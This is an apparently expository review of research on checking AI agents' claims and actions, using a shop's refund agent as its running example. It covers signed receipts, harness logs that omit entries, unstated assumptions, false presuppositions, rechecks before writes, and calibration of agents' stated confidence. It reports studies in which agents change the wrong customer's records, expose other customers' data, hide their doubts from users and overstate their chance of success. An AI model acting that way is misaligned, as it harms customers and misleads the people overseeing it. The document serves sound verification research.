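Basu tested the method on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with planted errors. The method caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts, and flagged 4% of the error-free scenarios. Each check took less than 15 milliseconds. Natural errors may be harder to catch, as they were for the document checkers.

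A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. Yesterday's receipt for another customer's $240 refund has a valid signature, so a careless checker might accept it as proof of a refund today. To prevent such swaps, *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds to each receipt the claim's exact position in the answer, the passage and version of its source, and a fingerprint of the events that led to the answer. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. When the citation and the log were separate, a checker caught only 18% of the cases in which a claim had been moved.

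A valid receipt also doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim, which Hu and colleagues test separately. Their integrity check rejected all 144 receipts they had tampered with, but a simple test of shared words accepted all 16 unsupported claims that resembled their source. The agent could, for example, attach a genuine receipt for a pending refund to the claim that it had issued the refund. A person or another system still has to check whether the receipt's meaning matches the claim's.

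If the payment system returns wrong data, the receipt will contain the same error. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims marked "fully verified" were correct, and most of the rest were wrong for this reason.

### Who keeps the record

All of these checks assume that the log is complete and accurate. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, the only record came from the harness, the software that calls tools for the model. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

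Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed a log since the harness wrote it, but not that the log was accurate to begin with. When researchers made one harness omit or invent log entries in 28 runs, its own integrity check passed every time.

Logs can also omit information when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected them and logged neither the calls nor the rejection. With one company's model, this or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs. Such gaps were much rarer elsewhere. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. They could see the gaps only because a separate program had recorded the messages between the harness and the model.

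A missing log entry can make an honest agent look dishonest. For example, if the agent reports that the software rejected its first attempt but the log doesn't show that attempt, a checker may wrongly mark the report as false.

The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its harness writes. For refunds, the shop already has one in the payment provider's own list. If the agent's signed log shows three refunds this morning and the provider's list shows four, the log may be missing a refund even though its signature is valid. Zhao notes that one well-documented exception contradicts a claim such as "every refund is logged", while supporting the claim requires evidence that no refund is missing. Other actions may leave no outside trace. If the agent writes that it has read the customer's earlier messages, the harness's log may be the only evidence.

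Approvals need a separate record too. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm required a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation for one email, but the firm's authorization server had no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the rule. If the shop requires a manager to approve refunds over $200, a system outside the agent's control should log the approval, with the order number and the amount.

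The shop can detect missing receipts by recording in advance which ones it expects. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) did this for an evaluation of trading agents by fixing a list of 30 runs before the first one started. When they withheld one run's final receipt, the verifier reported that coverage was inconclusive instead of passing the other 29. The shop could similarly number each refund request when it arrives, before the agent acts.

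Even a complete and accurate log can record the wrong action. If the agent refunded the wrong jacket, the log, the account and the receipt would all match its claim. The checker took the order number from the agent's lookup, so it would repeat the agent's mistake and pass the reply.

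## How can assumptions that an output never states be found?

A checker can find unstated assumptions by comparing the request with what the agent did and looking for choices the request left open. Language models can do part of this work; for short programs, the best combination of open models named about two thirds of the assumptions on a reference list. For an agent that issues refunds, though, a lookup that shows every matching order, or a check just before the payment, often catches more than any reading of the text.

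### What counts as an unstated assumption

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives a three-part definition for code written by language models. A statement is an implicit assumption of a program if:

- the request doesn't state it;
- the program behaves as if it were true;
- at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to a meaningfully different program.

Two programs are meaningfully different if they behave differently on at least one input that the request allows.

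The agent's choice between a customer's two jackets meets all three conditions. Suppose the blue jacket cost $240 and the black one $180, and the customer writes only that "my jacket" doesn't fit. The agent's refund call contains the blue jacket's order number, but refunding the black one would be equally consistent with the message and would pay out $180 instead of $240.

The third condition excludes trivial choices. The agent also chose to write "issued" rather than "processed", but this changes nothing for the customer. If the account holds only one jacket order, no other order fits the message, so the agent has worked out the answer instead of assuming it.

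An agent can take things for granted for four different reasons:

| Origin | What the agent takes for granted | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the request | "My jacket" means the blue one | The customer meant the black one |
| False presupposition in the request | The customer sent the jacket back on Monday, as the message says | No parcel has arrived |
| Unconfirmed goal | The customer wants the money | The customer wants a larger size by Saturday and didn't know the shop offers exchanges |
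| Belief that nothing has changed | Nobody has refunded the order, as the lookup showed | A colleague refunded it by phone a minute ago |

Wu's definition doesn't cover the missing parcel, because the customer stated that the jacket was on its way back. A careful reader can spot the gap in "my jacket" from the message and the order list, but only the warehouse's records can show that the parcel never came.

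Unconfirmed goals are hard to spot because the request can look complete. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects the chatbot to pay by credit card at the end of the month. Instead, it pays at once from the current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

To test whether models could infer such hidden goals, the researchers gave four models planning puzzles with some of the user's goals removed, along with the plan the user expected. On the type of puzzle it handled best, Qwen3.5-27B identified 75% of the hidden goals, but it found all of them without adding false ones in only 56% of the puzzles. No model asked a question unprompted, but the prompt had told them to name the goals, which gave them little reason to ask. When the researchers told the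 models to ask questions first, with another model playing the user, results improved greatly for some types of puzzle.

### Listing the assumptions in generated code

AssumptionMiner turns a program's hidden choices into a list that a developer can edit. In Wu's main example, a developer asks for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. The model's code protects passwords with MD5, an old and insecure method, and keeps sessions only in memory. The developer asked for neither. The tool then works in four steps:

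1. **Extract.** A language model receives the request and the finished code. The prompt tells it to list every design decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each.
2. **Record.** The model writes each decision as a structured record with a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity rating. It also assigns one of six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, storage, performance or security.
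3. **Link.** Ordinary software takes keywords from the record and searches the program's syntax tree, which breaks the code into functions, assignments and other parts. It then narrows each match to a small region of code.
4. **Revise.** If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, a safer method, a model rewrites only the linked region, using five lines of context on either side.

Wu tested the tool on 180 short programming tasks with 676 annotated assumptions. Combining two open models gave an F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.225 for a method that uses only the code comments.

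The 0.816 score is much less impressive than it looks because an extracted assumption counts as correct if it falls in the right category, even if it describes a different decision. Four of the six categories each appear in 75% to 86% of the tasks, so a program that always listed one assumption from each of those four, without reading the code, would score about 0.82.

On a stricter score, which requires the description to name the same design decision, the combined models reached 0.66. They named about two thirds of the reference assumptions, and about a third of their own entries matched nothing on the reference list. The score is approximate because software compared the descriptions' wording, and its results agreed with human judgment on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

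The reference list has a weakness of its own, since GPT-4o wrote it using the same extraction prompt. Wu and a second developer reviewed the 111 entries for 30 of the tasks and removed only two, which is good evidence that the listed assumptions are real. But they judged only the entries they were given, so their review didn't measure how many assumptions GPT-4o had missed. Nobody reviewed the entries for the other 150 tasks.

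The benchmark contains only five security assumptions, and they were hard to find. The open models scored about 0.5 on them even by the lenient measure. The tool also invented some. It listed an assumption that login tokens expire after an hour when the code had no expiry, so a developer who trusted that entry would be worse off than one who had no list.

Targeted revision kept changes small but sometimes broke the program. On average, it changed 24% of the text, compared with 31% when a model edited the whole program in place and 55% when a model rewrote the function from scratch. Only 83% of the programs from targeted revision compiled, while all of those from the other two methods did. Most failures happened because another part of the code still relied on the old choice.

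### What is lost outside code

Code suits this approach unusually well. Anyone can run two versions of a program on the same input to see whether a choice matters, and the syntax tree shows where the choice takes effect. A developer can also revise the code before anyone uses it.

A refund has some of these advantages. The refund call has a few definite arguments, such as the order number, the amount and the destination. A checker can test whether each value came from the customer's message, a record or the agent's own choice. If two orders fit the message and the call contains one of them, the agent has assumed which one the customer meant, and the checker can find this assumption without a language model. But the checker can't rerun the payment to compare outcomes, and a mistake costs money.

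Unstated assumptions are even harder to find in free text. If an agent writes a market report that treats "Europe" as the European Union, no single argument or line of code contains that choice. It may affect every figure in the report or none. Reviewers could also reasonably disagree about whether a different definition would have changed the conclusion. The scores for AssumptionMiner therefore don't apply to reports, plans or advice.

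### Looking for assumptions in requirements

AssumptionMiner examines finished code, while *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) looks for assumptions earlier, in the written requirements for software. It defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything a competent software architect must take to be true to implement it, except what the requirement states.

Their pipeline has six layers. A small language model flags words whose meaning seems unclear, and a larger one writes the assumption behind each word, the risk if it is wrong, and a question for the analyst. A classifier then sorts the assumptions into six categories, such as performance and security. The larger model suggests three to five possible answers, the analyst chooses or edits one, and software adds the answer to the requirement. For example, "Doctors can update patient records quickly" might become a rule that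 95% of updates finish within half a second.

HiddenLens scored an F1 of 0.79 on a dataset of 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions, against 0.46 for a list of vague keywords. The labels are doubtful, though, because Singh and colleagues call the annotation manual but describe a process in which a language model infers the assumptions. Their automatic scoring also counts a match when the wording overlaps enough, without checking that the two sentences express the same assumption.

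Singh and colleagues also define hidden assumptions as absent from the text and unmarked by any linguistic sign, but their pipeline starts by looking for vague words and stops if it finds none. It could flag "promptly" in an instruction to issue refunds promptly. It could easily miss the assumption in "Refund the order to the original card" that the card still works, because that instruction contains no vague word.

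Suggested answers can also introduce new assumptions. In the case study, the hospital had asked only for daily reports, but "reports" became the more specific "compliance audit trails with timestamped events" because the analyst picked that option from a menu.

### When the request itself is wrong

Questions often contain false assumptions. *CREPE* includes a question about how power plants store current, although power plants don't store current. A direct answer would reinforce the mistake, so the best reply corrects it.

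Research on this problem predates AI agents. *Natural Questions*, a dataset of Google searches, includes many that its documents can't answer. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) examined 100 of these and traced 30 to a presupposition that the document didn't verify. For example, someone who asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel assumed that they are sold. The paper proposed replying that the system couldn't verify that anyone sells them, which is more useful than "no answer found".

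For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judging by the most popular reply, about a quarter contained a false presupposition. Some of these were explicit, but many were implied by a cause the question assumed. One person asked why modern technology can't reproduce Roman concrete, which assumes that technology is the obstacle, but the top reply said the obstacle is a lost recipe. The models of the time were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed but struggled to tell whether it was false.

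Later methods are much better at rejecting false presuppositions, but they also reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested a range of methods on four question sets, including CREPE and (QA)², a 2023 benchmark of real search-engine questions. In almost all settings, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on questions without them.

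The cause was weak fact-checking. Even when the researchers supplied the presuppositions, the checkers tended to reject whatever they couldn't prove. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. MiniCheck, the small grounding checker, accepted about 10% of the true ones.

Wrongly rejecting true presuppositions matters because most questions are sound. The researchers labelled 100 real chatbot questions and found false presuppositions in about 13, though the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 21%. On a simpler set of factual questions, Gemini with web search rejected 94% of false presuppositions and accepted 76% of true ones. If 1,000 questions had one presupposition each, and 130 of those were false, a checker with those rates would correctly object to about 122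 questions and wrongly object to about 206.

When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% estimate, the best method was to ask the model the question without mentioning presuppositions. That weighting counts a bad answer to either kind of question as equally harmful. But for a shop about to pay out $240, wrongly assuming that a parcel arrived is worse than checking with the warehouse unnecessarily.

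### When the agent's tools contradict the user

Agents can look things up before they act, but they don't always use what they find. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping each request the same and changing what the search tool returned. One request was to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which presupposes that there is only one, when two reservations fit.

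| Search result when two reservations match | 36 earlier agents: runs in which they acted | Three newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When only one reservation existed, the earlier agents acted in 80% of runs. Seeing a count of two, with no further detail, therefore stopped some of them, but most still acted on the reservation they could see. The newest models always opened the second record and then did not act, though they acted almost every time when there was no sign of a second record.

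No instruction to the agent can fix a lookup that omits the second record. If the tool returns the same text whether one reservation exists or two, the agent will act equally often in both cases, at least until it asks the user. An instruction to be careful will therefore make it hesitate over single reservations as often as over double ones. In the experiment, adding such an instruction to the prompt reduced action on single records by more than 20 percentage points for most agents, but when the lookup returned only the first match, no agent's rate of action differed by more than 9 points between the two cases.

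A user's explicit claim can make agents more or less careful. In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder that contained one item. With the item count in view, 27 earlier agents deleted the folder in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about its contents, and in 28% when the user said it was empty. The agents seem to have checked the claim against the count. In the reservation tasks, however, 18 agents acted in 78% of runs when the user said there was only one match, and in 65% when the user didn't say this. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record they will change but trust claims about other records.

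The researchers then reproduced the problem in tau-bench, a simulated shop that many developers use to test customer-service agents. Its lookup returns the first customer who matches a name and zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same details and put that customer first. Thirteen earlier agents changed the wrong customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

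Returning every matching account cut changes to the wrong account to about 5% or less, but agents then revealed the other customer's data in roughly a third of conversations. The best design asked for the user's street and released an account only if the street matched. It ruled out both harms when the user gave the right street, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about as many as when there was no second customer.

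Collisions like this are rarer in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers planted one in every conversation. The shop can measure its own rate by counting the accounts that share the details its lookup uses.

### What falls when a statement is withdrawn

After finding a wrong assumption, a checker also has to find any later conclusions that depend on it. Suppose the agent decides that the customer means the blue jacket, that its purchase date puts it inside the return window, and that the shop therefore owes $240. The customer then writes, "Sorry, I meant the black one." The conclusions about the window and the amount are no longer supported, but the earlier identity check is still valid.

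In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a dependency map to record what each claim rests on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. A language model classifies each message as one or more of eight operations: observing, hypothesizing, supporting, undermining, revising, resolving, asking a question, or introducing something new to consider. Ordinary software then updates the map.

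To check a new statement, the software follows its links back through every claim that supports it. The statement passes only if all of those claims are active or resolved. When someone withdraws a claim, the software follows the links the other way and marks everything that depends on the claim, first directly and then through other conclusions.

In one of the researchers' scenarios, a software team chooses a design based on three assumptions, including that it won't need to support long-running documents. When that assumption fails, the map flags the design decision but not a separate decision about access control.

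Given a correct map, this method found exactly the right set of affected steps in all 64 test scenarios. Looking just one link back found the right set in only 13. GPT-4o got 61 to 64 right by reading the text, so the map's main advantage here is that it is fast, cheap and repeatable.

The map made a bigger difference when models answered questions from long streams of facts in which later messages replaced more than a third of the facts. On questions that required linking several facts, five models got 4% to 13% right with ordinary retrieval and 64% to 74% with the map. The benchmark supplied the updates in a structured form, but a version that extracted them from raw text did about as well on the shorter streams. In open-ended conversations, where statements are messier, the map raised the average score on questions that involved a revised premise only from 0.20 to 0.25, and it made no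 clear difference on other questions.

The map is only as accurate as the model's reading of the conversation. On a 13-turn technical discussion, the best model classified operations with an F1 of 0.91 and the worst with 0.59. The map also treats every recorded support as necessary, so it will flag a conclusion that has two independent reasons if either one no longer holds. And it can't contain an assumption that no message expresses. If the agent never wrote that it took "my jacket" to mean the blue one, the shop has to extract that assumption before the map can include it.

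### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts have long used a manual method called the key assumptions check. The US government handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes how a team writes down its current conclusion and then lists every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. The team asks why each premise must be true and what could make it false. It keeps the premises that the conclusion needs and watches for evidence against them.

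The handbook applies the method to the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC, when the working theory was a lone white man in a white van. A check would have marked the van as a weak premise, because white vans are common and witnesses make mistakes. The snipers were two people, neither of them white, in a blue car. The example is easy to follow but proves little, since the case had already been solved when the handbook was written.

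Better evidence is scarce. In a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that US intelligence agencies had made little effort to test whether structured techniques of this kind improve their analysis. A small pilot comparison suggested that reports written with these techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were more often correct.

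The method is too slow to use on every refund, but a shop could run it once on the whole refund procedure. If the team lists "the lookup returns every matching order" as a premise, a developer can test it in an afternoon, and the result will apply to every later refund.

### State it, ask, test it or recheck it

Zhao and colleagues propose letting an agent act on a claim only if it has seen that the claim holds, has an answer from the user, or has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. If the system changes quickly, the agent must also recheck the claim just before acting, since what was true at the lookup may no longer be true.

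| Response | Refund example | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumption | "I've refunded the blue jacket. Tell me if you meant the black one." | Too late if nobody can reverse the payment |
| Ask the user | "Which jacket do you mean?" | The user may not know the answer, and questions take time |
| Test it with a tool | List every jacket order on the account | The tool may hide or lack the relevant record |
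| Recheck before acting | Confirm that the order is still unrefunded as the payment goes through | Covers only the conditions that someone wrote down |

**Stating the assumption** is the easiest response, but agents often fail to do it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions. Agents that had held back became more willing to act. Twelve agents acted despite a count of two records, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs. The shop shouldn't assume that an undo button will make its agent more open about its doubts.

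A list of assumptions can also be too long for most readers to finish. Wu's programs averaged 3.8 assumptions in about 11 lines of code, and at that rate a 1,000-line program would have around 350. Severity ratings could help, but the model that extracts the assumptions also assigns the ratings, and Wu didn't test whether they identify the assumptions that matter most.

**Asking the user** works best when the agent distinguishes unclear requests from hard tasks, because a single low confidence score could mean either, and only an unclear request calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent give one score for its next action and another for how much the request leaves open. The second score runs from 0 (the request is complete) to 1 (critical details are missing), and the agent asks for clarification at 0.5 or above.

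Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half of the tasks. On the household tasks, the separate score raised the average F1 for asking at the right time to 0.68, a 73% improvement over a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks, it was only about 0.46. An agent that asked every time would score 0.67 on either set because half the requests were incomplete, so F1 is a poor measure of whether the questions are worth asking.

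Far fewer requests are likely to be incomplete in normal use than in tests, so more of an agent's questions will be unnecessary. On the shopping tasks, the best model asked about 83% of the incomplete requests, but its published scores imply that it asked about roughly 40% of the complete ones too. If one in ten of the shop's customers left something out, it would ask more than four unnecessary questions for every useful one.

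In Matsnev's study, average task success across five benchmarks fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the separate score, apparently because the models spent part of their reasoning on whether the request was complete. The study used a simulated user who supplied the missing details immediately, so it can't show how much the questions would annoy a real user.

A question also has to distinguish between the alternatives. In the tau-bench experiment, the two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning which account was right. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't identify a single account, and none followed an answer that did. For example, a customer who has forgotten one of two jacket orders may answer yes to "Is this your jacket order?", whereas "Did you mean the blue one or the black one?" requires a choice.

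**Testing with a tool** spares the customer a question, so it should come first when a record can settle the matter. The shop has to confirm that the tool shows enough of the records. Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini model review the source code of 418 lookup tools. Some of the tools from agent toolkits and public tool servers limit how many results they return, and about two in five of those gave no sign that more records existed. Most of these limits were ten records or higher, so they would rarely hide a second jacket, but they could hide a long-standing customer's older orders.

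**Rechecking just before acting** catches assumptions that have gone out of date. The simplest recheck blocks the action if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. This is safe, but it often blocks actions unnecessarily because most changes don't matter. For example, if a customer corrects a phone number while the agent is preparing a refund, the order record gets a new version number and the refund is blocked. A condition check tests only the facts the refund depends on, such as whether the order is still unrefunded and the approval is still valid.

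*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these checks on 16 operations in a real database, with harmful and harmless changes timed to arrive just before the write. Without a check, 45.5% of all actions were unsafe. Checking the record's version stopped every unsafe action but also blocked 80% of the actions that followed a harmless change. A condition check stopped every unsafe action that its conditions covered and blocked none of the harmless ones.

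For a recheck to work, the database must test the condition and make the agent's change in a single step. A separate check beforehand was no better than none when the harmful change arrived between the two steps. The surrounding software should also supply the version number. When the researchers let the models write it, some gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record, and 4.9% of the actions were unsafe.

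The condition check itself relies on an unstated assumption, that somebody listed every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it, and the check missed all five every time. The version check caught three of them. For large refunds, the shop might therefore accept the extra blocked actions that a version check causes.

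When an agent's action is blocked, the agent needs to be told why. In cases where retrying was never safe, four small models retried 48% of the time when told only that the version had changed, but 1.6% of the time when told which condition had failed and what the record now showed.

### When the auditor makes the same assumption

An auditor can list a choice as an assumption only after identifying an alternative. If the agent and the auditing model learned from similar text, both may treat the most common reading as the only one, and models tend to share errors. An auditor that always takes "refund" to mean money back on the card won't flag that the customer might have preferred an exchange. People who designed the refund procedure together can miss the same alternative.

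Counting matching orders and checking the shop's history of complaints can reveal assumptions that no auditor thought to list. If 30 of last year's 50 reversed refunds involved customers with two similar orders, the shop has found an assumption worth testing every time.

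## Do agents know how likely they are to be right?

Agents that state a probability of success usually put it much too high. In the main test on coding tasks, three models reviewed finished work, and their average estimates were 34 to 55 percentage points above the true success rate. The estimates vary more in how well they separate correct work from incorrect work, from little better than guessing to quite useful. Adjusting them using a record of past outcomes can correct the overconfidence, but it can't improve this separation.

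### Measuring calibration

Suppose the shop's agent ends each refund with a number, such as "95% sure this is correct". Let c be the stated probability, and let z be 1 if the work is right and 0 if it is wrong. By the definition that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the agent is perfectly calibrated if

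Pr(z = 1 | c) = c

for every value of c that it states. In words, 95% of the refunds it marks "95% sure" are right, 80% of those it marks "80% sure" are right, and so on.

Few agents state each value often enough to test this directly, so researchers sort outputs into bins, often ten of equal width. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and results:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |share that were right − average stated probability|

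The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − z)² over all outputs. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, gives itself an 80% chance of success on each, and succeeds at five. All ten tasks fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.30. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier total and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.34.

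If the agent says 50% every time instead, its ECE drops to zero and its Brier score to 0.25. But a reviewer still has no idea which five tasks failed, because all ten have the same number. The agent is now calibrated and has no discrimination at all. An agent can also have the opposite problem, as in the last row of this table:

| Stated probability | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
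| 80% for all ten tasks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% for all ten tasks | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the five successes, 80% for the five failures | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 |

The last agent is the worst calibrated of the three, but a reviewer who checked every output it gave less than 85% confidence would catch all of its failures without checking any correct outputs.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins. For example, suppose an agent says 70% for five tasks that all succeed and 78% for five that all fail. With ten bins, the tasks share a bin and the ECE is 0.24. With twenty bins, they separate and it is 0.54.

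The Brier score avoids this problem but mixes several things together. If a task's true chance of success is p, the expected score for stating c is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

In the ten-task example, this is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. The first term is smallest when c equals p, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating its honest estimate. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule. The second term reflects luck, and it shrinks as tasks become very easy or very hard. An agent that is right 95% of the time can score 0.0475 by always saying 95%, so Brier scores from tasks of different difficulty aren't comparable.

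### Results on single questions

Models can be fairly well calibrated on single questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each and compared their Brier scores, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

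Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored about 0.143 by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. Its actual score was better, which means its stated confidence contained information about which answers were wrong. The stronger models were slightly underconfident about facts they had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. They stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

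Calibration was much worse in *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions from many languages and cultures. When they said they were more than 90% sure, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the lowest ECE, at 0.34. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the best on the multiple-choice questions, had 0.39. A good calibration score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about another, so the shop would have to measure its agent's calibration on refunds.

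### A test on 100 coding tasks

An agent has to predict the result of a whole series of actions, which is harder than judging one answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that each attempt would pass the tests. It could read the code but not run it.

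The researchers collected these estimates in four ways:

- before the work, from the task description and the existing code;
- during the work, from the record of the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps;
- after the work, from the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code);
- after the work, with an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number.

The table leaves out the estimates made during the work. Most of its average estimates come from adding the published overconfidence to the true success rate.

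| Model and true success rate | When | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
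| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The agents were overconfident in all nine rows. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the score from predicting 50% every time. On failed tasks, 62% of the predictions gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while on successful tasks only 11% gave a chance below 30%.

#### Before and after the work

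For all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is. In one example, an agent was asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that it might not find the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw code that looked sensible and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

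The evidence for this advantage is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Even if timing made no difference, all three models would score higher at the same stage about a quarter of the time. The study does show that seeing the finished patch didn't give these reviewers a large advantage.

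#### Doubts during the work

Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. If anything, Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Its average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Over the same period, its calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its estimates became no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones (AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52).

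By contrast, Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its average estimate was still 67% at the last checkpoint. The rise could be luck, since it is based on only 22 successes.

#### Asking for bugs

The standard prompt asked the reviewer to estimate the chance that the patch was correct. The bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to find problems, such as unusual inputs the patch didn't handle. In one task, a patch that failed had added a book identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, saw that a later function would leave the identifier out of the result, and estimated 25%.

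This prompt lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.12 to 0.13 for every model. The share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. The average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

Any prompt that lowers every estimate will improve an overconfident model's ECE, even if the reviewer finds no more errors. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so it only became more pessimistic. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two models noticed some real bugs, though neither difference is statistically significant. The prompt is worth trying where a review costs little compared with a mistake, but the shop shouldn't assume that it will improve the ranking.

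### Newer models and other tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models with the same tasks. Related studies find overconfidence almost everywhere, but their findings differ on how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results on whether agents give higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. Five open-weight models searched the web for answers to hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the final step separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. The models were still badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 65% when about 31% of the runs succeeded. If a user had treated every final answer with confidence below 80% as a failure, they would have been right about 95% of those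 answers but caught only 46% of all failures.

Halfway through a run, the AUROC for agents' confidence was no higher than 0.60. Li and colleagues point out that agents often drop one line of search and start another, so their early confidence may refer to a line they later abandon. In one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch. On command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models.

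It isn't clear why final confidence worked so much better here than in the SWE-bench Pro study. A search agent can often check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, and an agent at a command line sees what its commands do, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code. If this difference is the reason, an agent's confidence should be more useful when it has tested its result, but none of these studies isolates the effect of testing.

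The studies also differ on how confidence changes during the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for a confidence estimate after each tool call on 499 easier coding tasks. All of them were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In the later study, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The working agent judged its own progress in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, while a separate agent read the record in the later one. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

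Matsnev found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five shopping, household and website benchmarks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long, specialized tasks also overestimated their final scores on average.

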